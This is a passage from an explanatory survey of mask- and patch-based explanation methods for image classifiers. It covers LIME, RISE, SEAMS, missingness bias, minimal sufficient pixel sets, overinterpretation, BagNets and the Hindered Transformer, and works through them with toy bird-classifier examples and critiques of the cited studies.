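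Even the equal-weight fit is poor here. It predicts 1.15 when both parts are visible, 0.70 when one is and 0.25 when neither is, so each prediction is off by 0.20. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a linear explanation may not be faithful when the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the image. They suggest estimating the quality of the fit from the same samples and showing that estimate to the user. They also note that no set of superpixels could explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

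LIME can only score whole superpixels, so if the program that draws them puts the wing and some sky into one region, the two get a single score. LIME's default program is an algorithm called Quick-Shift, according to *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019), which studied whether other algorithms would lead to different explanations. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) examines the same issue for classifiers of document images, where regions of similar pixels may not match words or lines of text. LIME also tests only a small sample of the possible masks. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) used LIME's default settings of 50 superpixels, which allow 2⁵⁰ masks, and tested 1,000 of them.

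RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation), which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced in *RISE* (2018), needs neither superpixels nor a linear model. It starts with a small grid, switches off each cell independently with a fixed probability, enlarges the grid to the size of the image, and shifts it by a random amount. Enlarging the grid blurs its edges, so some pixels are only partly hidden. After many such masks M, the importance of pixel i is

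a_i = E[ f(x ⊙ M) × M_i ] / E[M_i]

where ⊙ multiplies each pixel by its mask value and E is the average over masks. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, show that, if one ignores the blurred edges, a_i is simply the average score over the masks that leave pixel i visible.

In the bird example, if each part is visible half the time, the beak and the wing each get (0.90 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.925. The sky has no effect on the score but still gets 0.70, because the beak or the wing is often visible when the sky is. This value should be compared with the average score over all masks, which is also 0.70. A RISE value is therefore meaningful only relative to the values elsewhere in the image, and it would be a mistake to read the 0.70 as the sky's contribution.

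### Learning the mask

Instead of trying masks at random, Fong and Vedaldi treat the mask as something to optimize. Each pixel u gets a value m_u between 0 (hidden) and 1 (visible), and the altered image x_m blends the original with a replacement in those proportions. Gradual values let the program work out which small changes to the mask would help, in the same way as one trains a network. There are two versions of the problem:

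- To destroy the prediction, minimize f_c(x_m) + λ × (share of the image hidden).
- To preserve the prediction, minimize −f_c(x_m) + λ × (share of the image visible).

λ sets the penalty for a larger mask. Suppose λ = 1, and the beak and the wing each take up a tenth of the photograph. When the aim is to destroy the prediction, the quantity to minimize is 0.95 with nothing hidden and 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25 with both parts hidden, so the best mask hides both. Hiding only the beak gives 0.90 + 0.10 = 1.00, which is worse than hiding nothing. A search that hid one patch at a time and kept only improvements would therefore hide nothing.

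When the aim is to preserve the prediction, showing only the beak costs −0.90 + 0.10 = −0.80, and showing both parts costs −0.75. The best mask shows one part, and the wing would do just as well as the beak. The two versions thus give different pictures of the same classifier, one with the whole bird marked and one with only half of it. Neither picture is wrong, but a reader who sees just the beak in the second one shouldn't conclude that the classifier ignores wings. (A soft mask with a price on its size is also not guaranteed to be the smallest that works, which is why other methods search for minimal sufficient sets directly.)

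SEAMS, a recent method of the preserving kind, comes from Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?* It can preserve any output g of a network. This may be a class probability, a single vector that summarizes the image, or the vectors of all the tokens. It minimizes

E[ ‖g(A(x_M)) − g(x)‖² ] + λα

where x_M is the altered image, A is a random crop, rotation or other moderate change, and α is a budget that limits the mask's average value. Because the program redraws A at every step, a mask that works only at one exact position or brightness scores badly. The altered image has three ingredients:

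x_M = M · x + M″ · x_dist + N · x_blur, with M + M″ + N = 1 at every pixel

The program keeps the original pixels inside the mask M and fills the hidden region with a mixture of a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and a "distractor", a rotated, recoloured and partly blanked-out copy. Trędowicz and colleagues added the distractor to make the mask less likely to rely on colours and textures that survive blurring. Processing one photograph takes about 40 seconds with their usual 2,000 steps.

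In photographs with several objects of the same kind, such as a basket of strawberries, the SEAMS mask tends to cover only one or a few of them. Trędowicz and colleagues regard this as correct because the mask is meant to show what is sufficient for the prediction. The mask also depends on which class is being explained. For an image of an ice-cream sundae, a vision transformer gave "ice cream" a probability of 0.47 and "chocolate sauce" 0.44. The mask for "ice cream" covered the white scoop, and the mask for "chocolate sauce" covered the brown drizzle.

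They also compared two networks of similar size, the transformer ViT-S and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-Tiny. Masks from repeated runs on ViT-S overlapped by 0.62 on average (the shared area divided by the combined area), but masks from the two networks overlapped by only 0.13. Trędowicz and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks rely on different evidence. They may be right, but two classifiers that both accept either a beak or a wing could also produce different masks if one slightly prefers the beak and the other the wing.

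In another test, they kept the 10% of pixels that a mask from ViT-S ranked highest, filled in the rest, and gave the result to ConvNeXt-Tiny. The average probability of the right class was 53.6%, compared with 67.7% for ConvNeXt-Tiny's own masks and 43.9% for pixels scattered at random. Each network can evidently make some use of the other's evidence, so the two probably differ less than their small overlap suggests.

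### What to paint over the patch

All these methods assume that the replacement contains no evidence of its own. But a photograph with a grey or black square in it is unlike anything in ordinary training data, so the network may react to the square itself. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) called this problem missingness bias in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They blacked out parts of a photograph of a flatworm and ran it through a ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Depending on the parts they chose, the network classified the image as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling". Scattered black squares resemble a crossword, which may explain the first label.

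Jain and colleagues ran their main experiments on 10,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and removed patches of 16 × 16 pixels. With half of each image blacked out at random, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of the network's new labels had little to do with the original one. Predictions also changed quickly when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first, so the loss of important content can't explain the effect.

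To see how this affects LIME, they generated explanations with eight different fill colours and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, these patches agreed barely more than those from random explanations. In another test, they removed the top-ranked patches and checked how soon the prediction changed. They did this with four rankings: the network's own LIME explanation, one from a second copy of the network with a different random start, one from a vision transformer, and a random one. All four changed ResNet-50's predictions at about the same rate. Almost any set of black squares disrupted the network, so the test couldn't be used to tell the real explanation from a random one.

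Vision transformers can avoid this problem because they process a set of tokens and can run with some of them missing. To hide a patch, the program drops its token, and the attention weights spread over the remaining tokens. If three tokens had weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the program drops the first, the other two get 0.6 and 0.4. When Jain and colleagues did this with ViT-S, the predictions stayed spread across the classes. Many stayed the same even when large parts of the image were removed, and those that changed usually moved to a related class, such as from flatworm to sea slug. The network's own LIME explanation also did better than the other three in the removal test.

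The consistency result for ViT-S is weak evidence that the explanations are correct, because explanations that use no fill colour will agree across fill colours whether or not they are. The removal test is better evidence. Dropping tokens doesn't work for convolutional networks, and it can only remove whole tokens, so it can't hide a beak that takes up half a token without hiding the other half too.

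Jain and colleagues retrained convolutional networks with half the patches blacked out. ResNet-50 then handled black squares much better, and its own LIME explanation outperformed the others. But the retrained network has different weights, so explaining its predictions may not help explain a prediction made by the original network.

Other researchers have changed the fill but not the network. In 2014, Zhou and colleagues covered patches with random pixel values instead of grey, according to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016). *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* calls LIME's greyed-out samples unrealistic and proposes LIME-G, which fills the hidden superpixels with content from an image generator but otherwise works like LIME. The pictures should look more natural, but the generator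 may restore the evidence that was hidden. If a bird's beak is hidden, for example, the generator may well paint a new one. The score then stays high, and the original beak looks irrelevant.

Blur has a milder form of the same problem, since it leaves the rough colours and layout in place. Trędowicz and colleagues measured the effect for SEAMS on ten photographs, using masks that kept less than 2% of the image on average. ViT-S gave the target class an average probability of 0.934 when the hidden region was filled with blur and 0.682 when it was filled with grey. Switching from blur to grey lowered the probability from 0.932 to 0.341 for a spaniel and from 1.000 to 0.261 for a coucal, a kind of bird, but hardly changed it for a carousel.

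They interpret the gap as a measure of how much the mask relies on the coarse context in the blur, and they warn that a mask is sufficient only together with its fill. Some of the gap could also come from the grey itself, for the reasons Jain and colleagues gave. To separate the two, one would want at least the network's score for the blurred photograph with no patch visible. If that score is already high, less of the result can be attributed to the mask. Shapley values also depend on the score with nothing visible. In the bird example, if the score with neither part visible were 0.30 instead of 0.05, the beak's Shapley value would drop from 0.45 to 0.325, although the beak would be just as recognizable.

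A more careful fill, which estimates the missing pixels from their neighbours and adds some noise, can also give misleading results. Trędowicz and colleagues used it to test how well ViT-S recognizes an image from 10% of its pixels. The SEAMS masks gave an average probability of 58.8%, pixels scattered at random gave 51.6%, and a single box in the centre of the image gave 13.5%. The scattered pixels did well because they cover the whole image evenly, which lets the fill reconstruct much of it. This fill therefore puts methods that select compact patches at a disadvantage.

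The choice of fill can reverse a comparison between methods. Trędowicz and colleagues tested methods on a larger transformer, ViT-B/16, by removing pixels from the least to the most important and averaging the class probability along the way. With a constant colour as the fill, SEAMS scored 68.1 and Integrated Gradients, a method that doesn't learn a mask, scored 54.0. When they estimated the missing pixels from their neighbours instead, Integrated Gradients scored higher, at 83.1 to SEAMS's 80.2.

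## Finding the smallest set of patches that keeps the prediction

A learned mask such as the one from SEAMS marks a region that keeps the prediction, but part of that region may be superfluous, and a quite different region might have worked as well. Other programs test sets of patches directly. Let x_S be the image with only the patches in S visible, and let τ be the lowest class score that counts as keeping the prediction. Then S is a minimal sufficient set if

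f_c(x_S) ≥ τ, and f_c(x_T) < τ for every smaller set T contained in S

A minimal set can be larger than the smallest one. If a classifier recognizes a bird from its beak alone, or from its wing and tail together, then {beak} and {wing, tail} are both minimal, because neither contains a smaller set that keeps the prediction.

Checking minimality can take many model calls, since a set of ten patches contains 1,023 smaller sets (counting the empty one). Most programs therefore look for a 1-minimal set, meaning that masking any single patch in the set brings the score below τ. For ten patches, checking this takes ten model calls. The two properties are equivalent if revealing more of an image never lowers the score, because every smaller set then scores no higher than some set with one patch missing. Image classifiers often violate this condition, as a ladybug example will show.

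### Removing the least useful patch first

In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) used backward selection to find what they called sufficient input subsets. Their program starts with the whole image. It tries masking each visible feature (a pixel or a patch) separately, permanently masks the one whose removal leaves the highest score, and repeats this until every feature is masked. It then reveals the features in reverse order until the score reaches τ. The visible features form the first set. The program masks that set and searches the rest of the image for another, stopping when the remaining features score below τ.

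The bird classifiers from the discussion of Shapley values score 0.95 when both beak and wing are visible, so a threshold τ set at 90% of that score is 0.855. For the classifier that needs only one of the two parts, the program masks the sky and then either part, which yields two sets, {beak} and {wing}. For the classifier that needs both, it returns the single set {beak, wing}. The sets therefore distinguish two classifiers that have the same Shapley values. The second classifier also shows why the search runs backward. Revealing one part of a blank image raises this classifier's score only from 0.05 to 0.10, so a program that started with no patches would have very little information about which ones to add.

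The sets are always 1-minimal. At each step the program masks the feature that does the least damage, so if even that brings the score below τ, masking any other feature would too. Carter and colleagues also prove that masking all the sets together brings the score below τ. (If a completely masked image already reaches τ, the program returns no sets, since nothing in the photograph is needed to explain the label.)

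But the sets can't share patches. Suppose a classifier needs the head plus either the wing or the tail. Once the program has found {head, wing}, it masks the head, so it never finds {head, tail}.

The search takes p(p + 1)/2 model calls to rank p features. This is 1,225 calls for a 7 × 7 grid of patches, 19,306 for the 196 tokens of a typical vision transformer, and about 1.26 billion for the pixels of a 224 × 224 image. A program can run many of these calls in parallel.

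### Searching for several sets at once

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, allowed sets to overlap. They divided each image into 49 patches and counted a set as sufficient if it kept at least 90% of the full image's class score. Testing every set of ten patches would take about 8.2 billion calls to the classifier, so they used beam search, which keeps only a fixed number of promising sets at each step.

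The widest search starts with the 15 patches that rank highest on an ordinary heat map. It extends each of these with each of 15 further patches, tests all the resulting sets, and keeps the 15 that score highest. One step takes up to 225 model calls, and growing sets of ten patches takes about 2,000. The search took 28 seconds per image on average, compared with 3 seconds for Grad-CAM, which computes a heat map from a network's feature maps.

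Every set the search accepts reaches the threshold, but it may not be minimal, because a patch the search added early may become unnecessary once it adds others. Shitole and colleagues check for this in the next stage by removing each patch in turn.

That stage produces a structured attention graph, which doesn't use attention weights despite its name. The program picks three sets that overlap as little as possible and draws them at the top. Below each set, it draws the sets that remain after removing one patch, with their scores, and it continues downward until the scores fall below 40%. In the bird example, {beak, wing} is the only sufficient set both for the classifier that needs both parts and for the one in which each part adds its own share. The graph would distinguish the two classifiers, because removing the beak lowers the score to 0.10 for the first and 0.50 for the second.

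The graphs can also help explain mistakes. VGGNet, a convolutional network, labelled a photograph of a seashore "shopping cart" because of a fence. The probability of "shopping cart" was 52% with only the fence visible and over 83% with the fence and its reflection, but the reflection alone wasn't enough.

To test the graphs, Shitole and colleagues asked 60 students which of two partly masked images would get the higher score. Students with a graph averaged 8.6 out of 10 correct, while those with one of two kinds of heat map averaged 5.4 and 5.3. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports 57% accuracy without any explanation, so the heat maps gave no measurable help. The comparison favours the graphs somewhat, since they contain the scores of several masked images, and users could click on an answer to highlight the sets that overlapped with it. Another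 group, who saw only the sufficient sets in the graph's top row, did significantly worse than those with the full graph.

### Ranking pixels by responsibility

A grid limits how small a set can be, because a patch counts in full even if only one corner of it is useful. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) compares models using ReX, a program that narrows its search to pixels. ReX divides the image into four regions and tests every combination of masked and visible regions, which takes at most 16 calls. It assigns each region a share of responsibility for the label, based on how much the region influences the outcome. It then subdivides the regions in the successful combinations and tests the smaller regions. By default, ReX repeats this procedure 20 times from different random divisions and combines the results into a map. Finally, it reveals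 pixels on a blank background, in order of responsibility, until the network returns the original label.

The result is sufficient for that background but only approximately minimal. A pixel included early may turn out to be unnecessary, and a different order might have produced a smaller set. Finding an exactly minimal set is intractable in general. The number of calls depends on how far the program has to subdivide the image. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) reports about 6 seconds per image for two convolutional networks and 16 seconds for a transformer. These times include finding the other kinds of set described below.

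### Selecting units inside the network

In *DD-CAM*, Khadka, Kacker and colleagues (2026) search among the network's internal units. In a convolutional network, these are the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. In a vision transformer, they are the patch tokens that enter the last block. The program masks a unit by setting its values to zero. Each test takes little compute because the program only reruns the part of the network after the masked units.

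The search is an adaptation of delta debugging, which programmers use to reduce an input that crashes a program to the part that causes the crash. Suppose there are eight units, and the label depends on units 2 and 4 being active. The search goes as follows:

1. Masking units 1–4 changes the label, but masking 5–8 doesn't, so the program discards 5–8.
2. Masking 1 and 2 changes the label, and so does masking 3 and 4. The program therefore tests smaller groups, finds that it can do without unit 1, and discards it.
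3. It divides the remaining units 2, 3 and 4 in the same way and discards unit 3.
4. Masking either 2 or 4 now changes the label, so it returns {2, 4}.

This takes 11 tests, whereas testing every possible set would take 256. For M units, the number of tests grows roughly as M log M in favourable cases and as M² in the worst case. The result is 1-minimal because the program stops only after checking that masking any single remaining unit changes the label.

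Some networks, such as ResNet-50, add up the contributions of the feature maps at the end. For these, Khadka and colleagues test each unit only once, which takes M tests. They state that the result is still 1-minimal, but this isn't true in general. Suppose a label's lead over its only rival is −3 plus the contributions of the active units, and three units contribute 2, −3 and 5. With all three active, the lead is 1. Masking the first unit makes the lead −1, so the program keeps it. Masking the second raises the lead to 4, so the program discards it. Masking the third as well makes the lead −1, so the program keeps the third. But the third unit alone gives a lead of 2, so the first is now unnecessary, and a second pass would have removed it.

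To draw a heat map, DD-CAM weights each selected unit by how much the logit drops without it, adds the weighted units together, and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The guarantee doesn't carry over to the highlighted patches, because late feature maps and tokens also contain information from elsewhere in the image. DD-CAM also never masks the transformer's class token, an extra token from which the network computes its label and which already contains information from the whole image. Masking everything outside the bright area in the photograph itself might well change the label.

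### A share of the score or the top class

The programs also differ in what a set has to preserve. Kelly and colleagues object that the 90% rule in structured attention graphs doesn't require the original label to remain the top prediction. They also point out that a user can set the threshold so low that any combination of patches passes. ReX instead requires the network to return the original label.

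This objection only applies to less confident predictions. If the full image gives its label a probability above 0.556, then 90% of that is more than 0.5, and no other class can overtake it. But ResNet-50 gave one photograph of a ladybug a probability of only 0.46. A set of patches that kept 90% of this would need only 0.414, so another class could reach 0.586.

Requiring only the top class also has a weakness, because with 1,000 classes a label can come first with very little support. ResNet-50 correctly labelled a photograph of a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6, and ReX found a tiny set of pixels that kept the label with a confidence of 0.04. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that confidence is sometimes very low, and leave open whether the result means nothing below some level. A sensible compromise is to require both the label and a share δ of the original confidence, which Kelly and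 Chockler's definitions allow.

### Sufficient, necessary and complete explanations

Kelly and Chockler distinguish several kinds of pixel set:

- A sufficient explanation is a minimal set that keeps the label when the program masks everything else.
- A necessary explanation is a minimal set that changes the label when the program masks it and leaves the rest visible.
- A complete explanation is both sufficient and necessary, and contains no smaller set that is both.
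- A 1-complete explanation is a complete one that also reproduces the original confidence exactly.
- Adjustment pixels are those one has to add to a complete explanation to make it 1-complete.

The same definitions work for patches, as the two simple bird classifiers show.

| The classifier recognizes the bird from | Sufficient | Necessary | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| the beak or the wing | {beak}; {wing} | {beak, wing} | {beak, wing} |
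| the beak and the wing together | {beak, wing} | {beak}; {wing} | {beak, wing} |

The complete explanation is the same in both rows, so it can't replace the other two.

To find a complete explanation, Kelly and Chockler's program starts with a blank image and the original. It goes down the ReX ranking, revealing each pixel in the blank image and masking it in the original, until the model gives the first image the right label with enough confidence and no longer gives that label to the second. Each step takes two model calls. The new label for the original can show what the masked pixels contributed. When the program masked the complete explanation for a colobus monkey, ResNet-50 switched to "guenon", another monkey. The masked pixels, around the muzzle, had apparently helped it choose the species but weren't needed to recognize a monkey.

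For the washbasin, the complete explanation had a confidence of 0.757, higher than the full photograph's. The adjustment pixels brought it back down to 0.6, and the 1-complete explanation covered 82% of the image. On average, across three networks and three data sets, sufficient explanations covered about 4% of the image and 1-complete ones about 53%. Some of this gap may come from requiring the confidence to match to four decimal places, since the program keeps adding pixels until it happens to match.

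Adding a few pixels to a sufficient explanation can change the label. ReX found a small set of pixels in a photograph that ResNet-50 labelled "ladybug". Adding no more than 20 pixels from the same photograph changed the label to "eft", a young newt, even though ResNet-50 labelled the full photograph "ladybug". Kelly and Chockler therefore also define a stricter kind of sufficient explanation, which must keep the label whichever other pixels are visible. Their program only approximates this, because checking every combination would take far too many calls to the classifier.

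### How many sets there are, and how models differ

Shitole and colleagues searched the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set for small sets of patches sufficient for VGGNet's prediction. For about 80% of the images, they found a sufficient set of at most ten patches, a fifth of the image. Heat maps from Grad-CAM and I-GOS, a method that learns a mask, led to sets this small for only about 50%.

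Their figures for the number of disjoint sets are inconsistent. They report an average of 1.87 per image and say that two was the most common number. But in their breakdown of the same search, 79% of the images had one set, 15% had two and 3% had three or four, an average of about 1.2. It seems safe to say that at least 18% of the images had more than one disjoint set. The true share is probably higher, because wider searches found more sets. Allowing sets to overlap by one patch also raised the number considerably.

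Kelly and colleagues compared the ReX sets of 15 networks on 1,000 ImageNet images. The sets covered about 5% of the image for EVA Giant (a transformer with a billion parameters), about 14% for the ResNets and about 24% for the older Inception networks.

The sets from different networks also had little in common. Kelly and colleagues measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. The coefficient ranged from 0.14 for EVA Giant and Inception V4 to 0.30 for two more recent networks, ConvNext and ViT Large. Differences in set size explain part of the low overlap. Even if every set from EVA Giant lay inside the one from Inception V4, their coefficient would only be about 0.38. Kelly and colleagues also compared only the highest-ranked set for each network, so, as with the SEAMS masks, the measured overlap could be low even if the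 same sets keep both networks' predictions.

### Confident predictions from meaningless pixels

A sufficient set may make no sense to people. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) define overinterpretation as a network finding strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to a person. They used backward selection to keep 5% of the pixels, about 51, in each image from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes. The pixels they kept were single and scattered, and they set all the others to a neutral value. The table shows the results for ResNet18, one of their three networks.

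| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| full images | full images | 95.2% |
| full images | the selected 5% of pixels | 94.8% |
| full images | a random 5% of pixels | 10.1% |
| the selected 5% | the selected 5% | 95.0% |
| a random 5% | a random 5% | 51.3% |

On average, all three networks were slightly more confident in their predictions on the selected pixels than on the full images. Four people who tried to classify 100 of the sparse images got 19.2% right, compared with roughly 94% for people shown full CIFAR-10 images and 10% for guessing.

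On ImageNet, the network Inception v3 needed only 9% of the pixels on average to reach 90% confidence. For these larger images, Carter and colleagues used a faster search that uses gradients to mask many pixels per step. In a photograph of a pizza, these pixels were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table. For a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. Many sets lay along the borders of the photographs, although the objects are usually near the centre.

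Carter and colleagues conclude that the networks rely on real but superficial patterns in the data. Their main evidence is that new networks trained on only the selected pixels were about as accurate as the originals. Networks of one design could also learn from pixels selected using a different design, so the patterns aren't specific to one design.

The retraining result is weaker than it looks because the choice of pixels may reveal the label. The program that selected them had access to the full image and looked for pixels that favoured the first network's label. If it tended to keep pixels near the top for aeroplanes and near the bottom for ships, a new network could learn to read the label from the positions alone. A network that only recovered the first network's labels in this way would be right about 95% of the time, which is what the retrained networks achieved. Training a network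 on the positions without the colours would show how much this matters. Randomly chosen pixels can't reveal the label this way, so the 51.3% accuracy with them shows that a few pixels do carry real information about the class, though far less than the 95% would suggest.

Alternatively, the network's confidence may mean little because masked images are unlike its training data, as in Jain and colleagues' experiments. ResNet18's accuracy on random pixels was no better than chance. Backward selection tries over half a million masked versions of each image and keeps whatever raises the score, so it may find inputs on which this network behaves oddly. The selected pixels also worked badly for other networks trained on full images. A second ResNet18, which differed only in its random initialization, classified only 25.8% of these masked images correctly. Carter and colleagues take this to mean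 that many different patterns can support the same label, but the same result would be expected if the search exploits one network's quirks.

Carter and colleagues trained networks on images with a random 20% of the pixels removed. These networks needed larger sets of pixels to keep their predictions, and ResNet18's accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images rose from 75.1% to 80.4%. The experiments don't show whether the training stopped the networks from relying on superficial patterns or made masked images less unfamiliar to them.

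The size of a set is hard to interpret for the same reason. Kelly and colleagues suggest that the very small sets of some large networks may indicate overfitting, and that networks with large sets may just be worse at handling masked images. When a network was wrong, Carter and colleagues found smaller sets, while Kelly and colleagues found sets that were larger by about 2.6% of the image area. The two groups used different images, searches and definitions of "sufficient", so each result may hold in its own setting, but a small set is not a dependable sign that a prediction is wrong.

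The experiments show that networks can give confident labels to inputs that no person could recognize. They provide much less evidence about which pixels determined the label of the full photograph. Testing this requires at least masking the selected pixels in the original image and checking whether the label changes. If it doesn't, the pixels are sufficient but not necessary for the label, and the network may normally rely on the same parts of the object as a person would.

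### From single images to a whole class

A collection of sufficient sets can describe how a classifier treats a class if we can tell when patches in different photographs show the same thing. In *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, Rathore and Tadepalli (2025) match patches by part name. People label the parts, such as head, wing and tail, in a small share of the images. For each new image, the program finds a similar labelled one and compares the two using features from several layers of a network. It then gives each superpixel in the new image the name of the part it matches.

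The program uses beam search to find sufficient sets of superpixels, with the same 90% threshold as structured attention graphs. It then replaces the superpixels with their names, so a set might become the rule {head, wing, beak}. To build a short list of rules that covers as many images of the class as possible, it picks the rule that covers the most images, sets those images aside, and repeats with the rest.

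The resulting percentages can understate how often a rule works if each image is counted only under the first rule that covers it. Suppose {head, beak} covers 60 out of 100 images, {head, wing} covers 50, including 35 of those 60, and {tail} covers 18 others. The program picks {head, beak} first and {tail} second, because {head, wing} would add only 15 new images. A chart of these counts would then show {head, wing} at 15%, although it works for half of the images.

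Rathore and Tadepalli build the rules from 70% of the images and check how many of the remaining 30% the rules cover, which guards against rules that fit only a few photographs. They also point out that the same rule may hold for several classes. The rule {head, wing, beak} could be sufficient for dozens of bird species, because the name "beak" leaves out the shape and colour that distinguish one beak from another.

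Wrong names are another source of error. Across 158 classes, the program named 84.28% of the superpixels correctly. If errors were independent, all the names in a set of three superpixels would be right only about 60% of the time.

Rathore and Tadepalli also tried rules about how parts are arranged, such as "head above body", and removed every relation involving the background because they didn't consider it meaningful. If a classifier recognizes red-winged blackbirds partly by the cattails, a user needs to know that, and removing these relations would hide it.

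## Classifiers that score each patch separately

Finding sufficient sets takes many model calls because an ordinary network mixes information from the whole image, so someone has to mask patches to find out what they contribute. Some researchers avoid this by building a classifier that computes a score for each patch and then averages the scores:

s_c = (1/N) Σ_i s_c(patch i)

These classifiers compute the explanation as part of the prediction. Suppose the score for "red-winged blackbird" is 6, the average over 100 patches, and the patch with the red shoulder scores 90. That patch contributes 90/100, or 0.9 points, to the score of 6. Nobody has to choose a colour to cover patches with or a rule for dividing the credit among them.

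### BagNets

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built such classifiers by modifying ResNet-50. They replaced many of its 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, which cover only one cell of the grid, so the receptive fields stayed small. They trained three versions, BagNet-9, BagNet-17 and BagNet-33, named after the patch width in pixels. Each patch yields 2,048 numbers, which a linear classifier turns into one logit per class. The network averages these logits over all patches, then applies a softmax. It ignores where in the image a patch came from, like the older "bag-of-features" methods that inspired it.

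Those older methods had reached at most 75% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, meaning that the right class was among the five highest-scoring classes for 75% of the images. BagNet-17 reached 80.5%, about as good as AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. BagNet-33 reached 87.6%, even though a 33-pixel patch covers only about 2% of a 224 × 224 image. Larger patches also made the models behave more like an ordinary network. The logits of BagNet-9, BagNet-17 and BagNet-33 had correlations of 0.70, 0.79 and 0.88 with those of VGG-16. All three BagNets processed about 155 images per second, compared with 570 for ResNet-50, because they shrink the feature map less.

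To find out what the networks had learned about a class, Brendel and Bethge collected the patches with the highest logits for it across all validation images. This resembles the search for typical Paris patches, but ranks patches by the classifier's own scores. For the tench, a large fish, the top patches often showed fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for photographs. For book jackets they mostly showed text, which is why the networks confused book jackets with T-shirts and websites. The patches also explained individual mistakes. BagNet-33 and VGG-16 both mislabelled a photograph of a cleaver, and BagNet-33's strongest patches for "granny smith" showed the green edges of cucumber pieces, which look like an apple when nothing else is visible.

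In a BagNet, masking several patches at once changes a logit by exactly the sum of the changes from masking each one alone, provided the patches are far enough apart. Brendel and Bethge tested whether ordinary networks behave the same way. VGG-16 came close for image parts more than 30 pixels apart, but deeper and more accurate networks deviated more. BagNet heat maps could also identify patches that mattered to other networks. When the researchers masked the 100 small squares that BagNet-17 ranked highest, about 13% of the image, ResNet-50's average probability for its top class fell to 0.263. The best of four methods that used ResNet-50's own weights lowered it only to 0.379.

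They concluded that many networks of the time relied at least partly on collections of local features. That seems plausible for VGG-16. The masking result for ResNet-50 is harder to interpret, because Jain and colleagues later found that masking squares of an image can disrupt this network regardless of what those squares contain.

### Why averaging isn't enough

Many ordinary classifiers already end with an average. They average the vectors of the last feature map and apply a linear classifier to the result. As Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, points out, applying the classifier to each vector h_i first and averaging afterwards gives the same logits:

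W · (1/N) Σ_i h_i + b = (1/N) Σ_i (W · h_i + b)

ResNet-50 also has an exact score for every location, but its receptive fields are so large that a location's score may reflect something far away. Karjauv tested this by looking at grid cells outside hand-drawn boxes around the objects. In Swin and MaxViT, which use attention, at least one of these background cells had the object's class as its top prediction in 89.2% and 90.3% of the images. Covering the object reduced these figures to 35.8% and 37.9%, so much of the "background" evidence had come from the object. For ResNet-50, the figure only fell from 34.5% to 28.7%.

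Many ordinary vision transformers compute the label from the class token alone, but people often apply the final classifier to the patch tokens anyway and display the resulting scores. *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) did this for 25 classifiers. In 19 of them, the object's patches had a higher average score than the background in at least two thirds of the images. In four others, which also classify images well, this happened in fewer than a third of the images, and in only 1.4% for one of them, DeiT-S. A patch score shows how the model computed the class score only if the class score is a sum of such scores, and it describes the patch only if the patch's vector contains no information from elsewhere in the image.

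### The Hindered Transformer

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, changed the vision transformer to meet both conditions. In each layer of an ordinary transformer, all tokens first exchange information by attention. Each then passes through a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small non-linear network that processes one token at a time. The Hindered Transformer, or HiT, restricts both steps:

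- Patch tokens never exchange information. Token x_i only goes through the MLP, so it becomes x_i + MLP(x_i).
- The class token z collects information from the patch tokens by attention, so it becomes z + Σ_i a_i v_i. It never goes through the MLP.

The second restriction matters because an MLP would combine the contributions in a way that nobody could undo. Without it, the final class token is just its starting value plus everything that attention added in each layer. The last step is linear too, so the logit for class c splits into one term per layer l and patch i:

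s_c = b_c + Σ_l Σ_i w_c · (a_li v_li + k_l)

Here w_c and b_c are the final classifier's weights and constant for the class, and k_l is an equal share of the parts that don't come from any patch, such as the class token's starting value. HiT computes several sets of attention weights per layer, and a_li v_li is their combined result. A patch's value in the heat map is the sum of its terms over all layers, not just of its attention weights.

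The terms add up exactly, but they don't predict how the score would change if a patch were removed. Suppose one layer has three patches with attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their vectors contribute 2, 4 and 1 to the class score before weighting. Their terms are 1.0, 1.2 and 0.2, for a total of 2.4. Removing the first patch changes the other weights to 0.6 and 0.4, and the total rises to 2.8, even though the first patch's term was positive. In a BagNet, however, masking a patch doesn't change the scores of patches that don't overlap it.

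HiT also gives up some locality to gain accuracy. It starts with patches 8 pixels wide and twice replaces each 2 × 2 block of tokens with its average, a step called token pooling. By the last layers, each token covers 32 × 32 pixels, or 16 of the original patches. The heat map divides such a token's contribution equally among them, so a patch containing a beak gets the same share as the other 15. Jeanneret and colleagues found that the last layers contribute most to the score, so this affects much of the map.

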